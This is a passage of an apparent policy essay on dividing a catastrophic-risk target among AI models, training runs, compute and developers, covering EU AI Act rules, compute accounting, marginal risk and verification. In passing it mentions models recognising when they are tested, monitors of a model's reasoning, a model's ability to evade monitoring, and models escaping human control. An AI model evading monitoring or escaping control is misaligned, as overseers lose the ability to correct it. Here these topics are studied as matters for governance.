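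Treating new checkpoints as the same model prevents a lot of splitting, but the risk of that "one model" can then change a great deal. Much of this change comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems or behaving well. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved through later training alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also credits reinforcement learning with large gains in mathematics and in the ability to pursue goals as an agent.

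If SemiAnalysis is right about the base model, all of these would be one model under the Commission's definition. OpenAI could not have claimed a new share with each release, but a risk estimate based on tests of GPT-4o would have been badly out of date by the time o3 was released. A regulator that counts this way has to measure the same model repeatedly. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life.

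The distilled version is harder to classify. The Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop a model, which suggests that the student is part of its teacher's lifecycle. But if the student had its own large pretraining run, it looks like a new model. The guidelines also let a developer leave the teacher's training out of the student's compute total, although the compute used to generate any non-public training data does count. A student can therefore have much of its teacher's ability but a small compute total. And if a rival distils Alder's model by collecting its answers through a public interface, the rival never uses Alder's weights, so it would be hard to justify calling the result a modification of Alder's model.

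When a developer offers a model family in several sizes, the number of models counted depends on how the developer made them. Suppose one developer, Alder, pretrains its small, medium and large versions separately. It has three models. If another, Birch, pretrains only a large version and shrinks it to make the other two, it may have just one. Alder would then hold three times as many shares as Birch, even though customers might not be able to tell the two families apart.

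Alder's combined service gets no share of its own on either count, because the duties attach to each model inside it. This works only if combining the models adds no danger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that two models with different strengths may help a malicious user more together than either would alone. If so, testing each model separately and adding up the results would underestimate the total risk.

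### What the one-third rule lets through

Under the Commission's definition, Alder cannot gain a share by renaming a checkpoint, fine-tuning its own model or hiring someone else to do it. It can gain one by paying for another large pretraining run, but few developers would do that for the share alone.

Outsiders have more room. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company can spend just under 10²⁵ on modifying it without becoming its provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But someone can strip out a model's safeguards with very little computing power. (The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle still treat a small but dangerous change as significant.)

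The rule also compares each modification separately with the original model. Four unrelated companies could in turn add 30% of the original training compute each, more than doubling the total, without any of them crossing the threshold. Compute estimates are also allowed a 30% error, so a company that reports using 26% may have used almost 34%.

More strangely, the number of sources can depend on whether the original developer discloses how much compute it used. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk, and neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute, must use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for becoming a provider. Suppose Alder used 10²⁶ FLOP, and an outsider spends 5 × 10²⁴ on a modification. If Alder has published its figure, the outsider is not a provider, because it has used only 5% of that amount. If Alder has kept the figure secret and the outsider cannot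 estimate it, the outsider becomes a provider by exceeding the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

An outsider that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the line takes on the full duties to assess and reduce the model's risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen such a large change. In a system of risk shares, the regulator would also have to decide whether this new provider gets a new share or takes part of the original developer's. If it gets a new share, Alder could license its weights to a friendly company for heavy retraining, and the two would hold two shares unless the regulator could show that the other company was acting on Alder's behalf.

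### What a model evaluation can measure

A share is of little use unless someone can check whether a model stays within it. The usual check is a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an evaluation in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The evaluation measures how much the model improves their success rate.

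Such a trial can give good evidence about one link in a causal chain. To turn the result into a risk, an analyst needs several other numbers. Let N be the number of serious attempts a year in which someone uses the model, p₁ and p₀ the chances of completing the tested steps with and without it, and h the chance that completing them leads to a catastrophe. When the result is small, the added annual risk is roughly

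N × (p₁ − p₀) × h.

Suppose the trial finds that the model raises the success rate from 2% to 5%. With ten attempts a year and a 1 in 100 chance that success leads to catastrophe, the model adds an annual risk of 30 in 10,000. With one attempt a year and a chance of 1 in 1,000, it adds 0.3 in 10,000. The risk differs by a factor of a hundred even though the evaluation result is the same. The number of attempts and the chance that success leads to catastrophe depend more on terrorists, laboratories and public health systems than on the model.

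Evaluations are better at comparing models, as long as the models still score well below the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Near that ceiling, a much stronger model scores almost the same as its predecessor.

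A poor result can also mean that the evaluators failed to draw out what the model can do, and developers are sometimes unsure about their own models. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. That seems like the right way to handle the doubt, but a regulator that had to give the model's risk as one number would have had no obvious number to choose.

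### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a yardstick that is much easier to quantify. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means the model predicts the text better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning that the model's uncertainty is, on average, that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

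Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, and expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

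Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

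The proposal is somewhat urgent because pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

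Even if every developer agreed to it, a perplexity limit would cap capability rather than apportion risk. Ten models just within the limit would all comply, though together they might well pose more risk than one. Like the proxy modelled on bank capital rules, perplexity does not measure the probability of harm. A model with strong safeguards and a few hundred vetted users would get the same score as the same model with no safeguards and a billion users.

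Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised different objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The most damaging objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

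Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train in ways that worsen the loss without making the model worse. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another problem from Kaplan's reply, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

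Anthropic has a commercial interest here. Davidmanheim points out that its models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, so they would sooner reach a limit that ignored this difference. If two models each have a total surprise of 1,400 units on the same passage, the one that divides it into 2,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.7, and the one that divides it into 2,800 has 0.5. Regulators could correct for this by measuring surprise per character, and OpenAI staff quickly said an adjustment would be easy. The objection about reinforcement learning, which is based on OpenAI's own models, is much harder to resolve.

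It also applies especially to a regulator that used the Commission's definition of a model. GPT-4o and its successors would count as one source with a nearly constant loss, so the improvement would show up in neither the number of models nor the loss. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would cover much more of what matters, though none of them is a probability either.

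### Marginal risk, one release at a time

Because a model's absolute risk is hard to estimate, developers often ask how much risk a release adds. The answer depends on the baseline, and Koessler and colleagues left open whether the baseline should include AI systems that already exist. If it does, each release can look safe while total risk keeps rising.

Suppose the annual risk of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and a country's risk target allows AI to add at most 5 in 10,000 to that risk. The country treats any release as acceptable if it adds no more than 3 in 10,000 to the annual risk at the time of its release. Three developers release one model each, in the order A, B, C.

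| Release | Total risk before | Total risk after | Added by this release | Added by AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

All three releases pass, and AI ends up adding 8 in 10,000, well over the target of 5. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. If R₀ is the risk at the start and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the risks after each release, then

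(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃ − R₀.

The marginal risks add up to the increase in total risk. But if each developer compares only its own addition with a limit, and treats the risk level left by the previous one as its starting point, the total can keep rising without any developer exceeding the limit.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Suppose a trial cannot detect an increase of less than five percentage points in novices' success rate. Five successive models could each raise the rate by four points, for a total of 20, without any trial detecting a difference between a model and its predecessor. Comparing each model with a fixed early baseline would reveal the rise by the second release.

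Marginal risk can also disappear when models are substitutes. Suppose now that A, B and C are equally capable and equally unguarded, and that a terrorist needs only one of them. Any one alone would add 6 in 10,000 to the risk, and so would all three together. The first model released then accounts for the whole increase and the later two for none, which rewards developers for waiting. Once all three are available, withdrawing any one would leave the risk unchanged, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk.

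One repair is to average the risk each model adds over every possible order of release. This method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, would charge each developer 2 in 10,000, and the charges would add up to the right total. But the regulator would need a risk estimate for every combination of models. Three models have eight combinations (counting the one with no models), and twenty have more than a million.

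### The baselines companies choose

Williams and colleagues examined company policies as of October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy was stricter, requiring the company to rigorously confirm the competitor's position, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not prevent one, because the least careful developer still determines how far the others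 may lower their safeguards.

Google DeepMind said it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools such as internet search, which might include other AI models.

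Meta's baseline was the most permissive in one respect, because a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". None of the three interchangeable models in the example would meet that condition, even though together they add 6 in 10,000 to the risk.

Developers who compare themselves with competitors also need to know a lot about them. Williams and colleagues note that a company may overestimate a rival's capabilities because of its publicity, or underestimate safeguards the rival keeps confidential. Competitive pressure encourages both errors.

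A second unguarded model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if malicious users already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The argument that a second model adds no risk is weaker for accidents, since more people using poorly guarded models means more chances for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues find the argument least plausible for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model could roughly double the risk that at least one escapes.

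There is still a good case for marginal risk. It is usually easier to measure, because a trial can compare people with and without a model but cannot observe a catastrophe that has never happened. It also fits the decision a regulator faces. If blocking model C would reduce risk by only 3 in 10,000, the regulator should weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of blocking it, however much risk A and B have already created. A new model might even reduce total risk by drawing users away from one with weaker safeguards, and a rule based on absolute risk could keep it off the market.

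Other industries use marginal risk without the same drift. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Because their baseline is good current practice, safety can only stay level or improve. A developer that takes its least careful competitor as the baseline uses the same method but lets standards fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

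A regulator could use marginal risk to decide on individual releases and still keep a running total from a fixed date. In the example, it would see before the third release that A and B had used up the target. Someone would then have to refuse C or make A and B reduce their risk, and choosing between these requires a rule of division, which marginal accounting does not provide.

### Who answers for a model, and who can still control it

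Under the AI Act, the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name is usually the provider. It remains the provider even if another company hosts the model for download or a customer runs a copy on its own computers. A customer that builds a product on the model is responsible for the product. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, a company that brings the model in anyway as part of its own product becomes the model's provider instead.

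Under a system of risk shares, the outright sale of a model would need a further rule. It seems natural for the share to pass to the buyer with the weights, but if the seller keeps a copy, two organisations control the same model and a single share has to cover what both do.

Theft is worse, because the thief will not report to a regulator. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against theft. A regulator could reflect this duty by including theft in the model's risk from the start. Suppose a model poses an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 in its developer's hands and 20 in 10,000 in a thief's, and the chance that a thief has it in a given year is 5%. Its risk is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.95 in 10,000. Making theft practically impossible would remove nearly half of that risk, so the developer has a reason to pay for better security.

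When several models contribute to the same harm, a developer may be liable even if the harm would have happened without its model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. No single mine could have prevented the illness by protecting its workers, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A developer that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then weakened them because a rival had none might have a particularly weak defence, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

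A developer has the most control over a model before releasing it. After release, the developer can still retrain, restrict or withdraw the model, but only while nobody else has the weights.

The best argument for dividing risk by model is that release gives the regulator a convenient time to enforce a limit, which few other units offer. Evaluators already test particular models, developers already build many of their safeguards into the weights, and an identifiable person has to decide whether to release each model. Before release, the regulator can have recent test results while the duty holder is seeking its permission, and it can refuse before copies spread.

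For some risks, however, market release may be too late to start counting a model. The AI Act's definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could therefore spend months using a model internally to help build its successor, risking theft or loss of control, before a system tied to market release counted the model.

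## Dividing by training run and computing power

A training run begins months before anyone can release the resulting model, so a regulator that counts runs can act earlier than one that waits for a market release. It could give every run an equal share of the risk target or divide the target in proportion to the FLOP each run uses. Dividing by FLOP is strictly a rule for splitting the target, and it would also work for developers or data centres.

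The two schemes can favour different companies. Suppose the target for one year's runs is 10 in 10,000. Alder carries out one run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Birch carries out two of 10²⁵ each. If each run gets an equal share, Alder gets 3.3 in 10,000 and Birch gets 6.7. If shares are proportional to FLOP, Alder gets 8 and Birch gets 2.

Giving each training run an equal share invites developers to split their runs, because they already train in stages. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model adapted from an open-weight one, describes continued pretraining, three rounds of training on preferred answers and two of reinforcement learning. If each stage counts as a run, that one model gets six shares. (Its developers also changed the weights twice without any training, by editing some directly and by merging models.) Toner and Fist, summarising a series of workshops on AI regulation,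 expect developers to look for creative ways to count compute if strict rules depend on it. They compare this to bank customers who break up large payments to stay under the $10,000 level at which American banks must report them.

Dividing by FLOP removes the gain from splitting a run, since the parts add up to the same total. But it lets a developer buy a larger allowance by buying more chips. If Alder doubles its run to 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its share rises from 8 to 8.9 and Birch's falls from 2 to 1.1, although Birch has changed nothing. Dividing by FLOP also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their compute, whereas a threshold gives them a reason to understate it.

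### Estimating the compute in a run

The European Commission (2025) gives two methods in an annex to its guidelines. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second and U the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve on average. The other method starts from the model. For many large language models,

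C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

For example, a run on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), at 40% of each chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, uses 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the hardware method. If the model has 500 billion parameters and the developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the other method gives 6 × 10²⁵. The run is about six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over half of the 10²⁶ threshold in the rescinded US order.

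The least reliable number in the hardware method is usually U, the utilisation rate. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, estimates that training took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Its developers put utilisation at 21% of peak in pretraining and 8% in one later stage. If they had assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, their pretraining figure would have been 2.4 times as high. The model would still be far below the threshold, but if shares were set by FLOP, its allowance would more than double.

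### The case for counting compute

A large training run is hard to hide and easy to interrupt. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that such runs depend on huge, expensive data centres and on chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, each only once or twice a year.

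Developers also have to plan all this in advance, so they know how many chips they have reserved and for how long. The Commission's formula accepts expected values as well as achieved ones, so a regulator can have an estimate before the model exists. Belfield suggests that developers first give notice of a run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval, as they would for a rocket launch or some dangerous biological experiments. The government could halt a run that broke the rules, which would stop the risk earlier than a regulator could with any other unit.

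Computing power is concentrated, but the degree is easy to overstate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is presumably too scattered for a frontier training run, though better methods of training across distant sites would change that. Belfield concedes that distributed training, or large gains in algorithmic efficiency, would make the approach much less attractive.

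Timing is a more basic difficulty. The regulator has the most control before a run starts, but that is also when it has the least evidence, because there is no model to test. If a run finishes in March and the model stays in use for three years, a share for that run covers the danger of theft or loss of control during training, but not the risk from the model afterwards. To cover that risk, the share would have to pass from the run to the model, which brings back the problem of defining a model.

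### What counts as training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that training compute will get harder to measure, and they give four examples of questions that a law would have to answer, each of which can substantially change the total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the US order with the 10²⁶ threshold never specified whether fine-tuning counted. The EU's AI Act does count it.

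Their first question concerns synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. When the data is not public, the Commission counts the compute spent generating it, including any samples the developer throws away. Suppose a developer generates 100 tokens for every 10 it keeps, using a model as large as the one in training. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 200 in all, and training on the 10 tokens kept takes 60. The total is 260 operations per parameter if all generation counts, 80 if only the kept samples count, and 60 if no generation counts. The number of training runs is the same in all three cases, because generating data does not change any weights.

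Public synthetic data do not count, since the Commission thinks they may be indistinguishable from other public material. A developer could exploit this by publishing its data before training on them. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest still counting any data the developer itself released in, say, the six months before it started developing the model.

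If a run crashes 70% of the way through and restarts from a copy saved at 50%, the chips do 120% of the planned work. The hardware method gives 120% and the size-and-data method gives 100%, so developers could report either figure unless the regulator tells them which method to use. If each run gets one share, the regulator must also count the restart as part of the original run, or developers with unreliable equipment would get extra shares.

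The other kind of failure is an experiment that the developer abandons. The Commission leaves out compute that helps only through what people learn from it. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer uses on a project before the final system, because a narrow definition lets companies move work outside it. The choice of definition can change which of two models counts as having used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, but probably more in total when experiments are included.

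The table applies both definitions to an invented model of Alder's, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Alder's spending | Amount | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Abandoned attempts at the model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | 5 | 0 | 5 |
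| Total | 16 | 8 | 16 |

The model is under 10²⁶ on one count and well over it on the other. Whether teacher models are counted makes the largest difference. Casper and colleagues credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting them, but the final version does not. They would exempt only training or testing that solely reduces risks to society, so that developers do not cut back on safety work to stay under a threshold. They admit that companies may present other work as safety research, and would require an itemised report that auditors can check.

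Continual learning makes it unclear when a training run ends. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes on learning from its users, using 10²³ FLOP a day. It reaches the 10²⁶ threshold after 100 days in service if that learning counts, but otherwise stays below it however much it changes. The EU rules can support either reading. The Act's preamble mentions methods that improve a model "prior to deployment", while the Commission wants to include any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against the broadest approach, counting all the compute used to run such a model, because the total would then depend on its popularity as well as its ability. Under equal shares, a run that never ends would hold one share forever unless the regulator divided it into years.

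Their last question is about models that other models help to design. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient architecture, and its developer uses this to train a powerful successor with only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The successor's own compute is below both thresholds. Adding its designer's compute would put it above them, and perhaps also every later model that depends on the discovery. If a developer used AI throughout its research, almost all its models would then have compute from earlier models added to their totals. The Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by humans might not apply, since an AI system made the discovery.

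### Whether more compute means more risk

Even a perfect count of FLOP would be useful only if it tracked risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours strict limits on compute but calls it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy for risk. The paper contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can estimate risk from long experience of failures.

Small reasoning models are a problem for the proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, although it was unlikely to have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. Large training runs also don't always produce much better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

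A deeper objection is that a developer or user can improve a model's performance after training by spending more compute each time it answers (inference compute). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds, would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above them, if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

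Ord notes, however, that many techniques stop benefiting from extra inference beyond some point, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Few users could pay 10,000 times the normal price for every question, but someone planning an attack might need that level of performance only for a few difficult steps. The high price may therefore limit catastrophic misuse less than it limits ordinary use.

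Reinforcement learning weakens the proxy in a different way, because a FLOP of it does not produce the same improvement as a FLOP of pretraining or inference. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Ord therefore expects most further progress of this kind to come from longer reasoning at the time of use, which a count of training compute leaves out.

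Some of the early criticism is now dated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that laws built on pretraining could lose their effectiveness, at a time when leading developers were reportedly struggling to gain much from larger pretraining runs. Cotra and Denain's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures shows that pretraining has since sped up again. But better methods can also lower loss, so this does not restore a fixed link between FLOP and ability. By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) was calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", citing inference, the tools and software around a model, and the compression of able models to run on consumer hardware.

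If a developer has a model reason at length to produce better training data, and then trains a successor on that data, the Commission's rule on private synthetic data counts the compute used for that reasoning. It does not count the inference that users pay for later.

Ord considers counting that later inference toward the threshold, but points out that the law would then regulate dangerous uses of objects instead of dangerous objects. Two customers with identical weights could be on opposite sides of the threshold. A regulator could still work with this rule, but the unit of account would be much closer to a deployment than to a training run.

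### From a filter to a share

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections, because they want to use compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues proposed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. Ansari regards training compute as a useful pre-screen that cannot be a whole regime. This defence of compute as a first filter seems right.

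If a compute filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on an evaluation, but the evaluation corrects the mistake. No later step corrects an error when FLOP sets the developer's share of the risk. Suppose two runs use 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, their models pose risks of 2 and 4 in 10,000, and the target for their combined risk is 5.5 in 10,000. The total has to fall by only 0.5. Dividing the target in proportion to FLOP gives the smaller run a share of 0.5 and the larger one 5, so the smaller must cut its risk by three-quarters while the larger could increase its risk. This division would be fair only if ten times the compute meant ten times the risk, which nobody has shown.

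Treaty proposals suggest that experts disagree widely about what a given amount of compute implies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban outright any training run above a threshold, and the thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

A regulator could instead set a compute threshold and give each run above it an equal share of the risk target. It would need to reserve part of the target for runs below the threshold. A hundred of these smaller runs, each adding a risk of 0.1 in 10,000, would use up a target of 10 in 10,000 without being counted.

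The number of models above a compute threshold would also change over time. Epoch AI projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting any later training as part of the original run. If all of them held equal shares of a target of 10 in 10,000, each share would fall from about 0.33 in 10,000 to less than 0.05 in 10,000. Raising the threshold would protect the shares of the largest runs, but it would move more models into the part of the target that nobody tracks individually. The EU already faces a similar choice with its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed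 to changing it.

### Checking the reports

Compute can be measured in principle, but regulators mostly have to rely on the figures developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical means of checking those figures.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes data centres that keep a register of what their chips do and let inspectors verify it, to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. The register would have to be nearly complete. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for about 92% of them to rule out one hidden run of that size, and over 99% to rule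 out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors also need to tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody was trying to deceive them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a classifier hardened with examples of evasion. It detected all three runs in which training shared the hardware with declared work. However, it also flagged every sample of one ordinary stage of inference, in which a model reads its prompt, as training, so an inspector who acted on its alarms would accuse many honest companies.

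Meters on the chips would be more direct. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware-backed measurements could give more confidence that a report came from the chips in question. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Secure meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

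Cloud companies could report much sooner. They already record chip-hours, hardware types and networking for billing, and Ansari rates this as deployable now. They can also cut off a customer. Some frontier developers mainly rent their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so their cloud providers could confirm their figures. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to do this, and one that rents can split its work among several providers, each of which sees only part of it.

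A cloud company's billing records show how many chip-hours a developer bought, but not which of them went into the final training run, failed experiments or answering users' questions. The broad count of training compute that Casper and colleagues prefer is therefore easier to check than a narrow one, and the cloud company can most readily confirm a total for the whole developer.

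## Dividing by developer

If each developer holds one share, a single limit covers everything it does, including selling models, running models that only its own staff use and storing weights on its servers. Alder then gains nothing by publishing another checkpoint or splitting a run into stages. But the regulator must decide what counts as one developer. Defining a developer as the organisation that trains a model and decides on its release works only in simple cases.

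### Where a developer ends

Subsidiaries are the easiest of the hard cases. Suppose Alder spends $1.8 billion a year on AI research and moves the work into three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. None of them would meet the $1 billion trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan use as an example. A regulator that gave every company an equal share of the risk would also give Alder three shares instead of one.

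Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this objection and list ways American law already handles it. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" between a company and an owner who has abused the separation. Bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. They think these techniques might work even better for AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

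Common control looks the most useful of these for risk shares, since a regulator can apply it before anything goes wrong, whereas courts usually pierce the veil when somebody is already trying to collect damages. But the banking test would need adapting. Under US law, a company that holds at least 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares controls the bank. If a cloud computing company that trains its own models owned 30% of Alder, the same test would make them one developer, even if the cloud company had no say over when Alder releases a model. If it owned 30% of Birch too, all three would come under one limit. An investor with 24% of each of five start-ups would control none of them, and each would have its own risk share.

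It might be better to ask who can stop a training run or hold back a release. This is close to Tarsney's idea of counting each thing that someone can control independently as a separate unit.

By that test, a cloud company that only hosts Alder's model is not its developer, even though it could shut the model down and a break-in at its data centre could expose the weights. The simplest rule assigns the risk of a break-in to Alder, which chose the host and can write security terms into the contract. If Alder lets the cloud company retrain the model and release the result, the cloud company also becomes a developer.

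The same rule applies to contractors, but a single breach at a contractor that works for both Alder and Birch could expose both companies' weights. The regulator can count this risk in both companies' totals. The sum of the totals will then overstate the chance that a breach happens somewhere, which is safer than understating it.

Joint ventures are harder to handle. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each own half of Cedar, whose model poses a risk of 3 in 10,000. If Cedar gets its own share, any two developers can create a new share by founding a company together. If the regulator assigns the full risk to both parents, it counts that risk twice. Assigning half to each parent avoids this, but if Cedar's risk then doubles, it is unclear which parent has to reduce it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for reporting companies' emissions, lets companies count a joint venture either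 by their stake in it or by whether they control it. Control seems better for catastrophic risk. The regulator could require the parents to name one of themselves as Cedar's duty holder before training starts, and assign the full risk to that parent.

A merger raises the question of whether a company owns its share. Suppose four developers divide a target of 12 in 10,000 equally, so that each has 3 in 10,000, and then two of them merge.

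| Rule after the merger | Merged company | Each of the other two | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps both shares | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| The regulator divides equally again | 4 | 4 | 12 |
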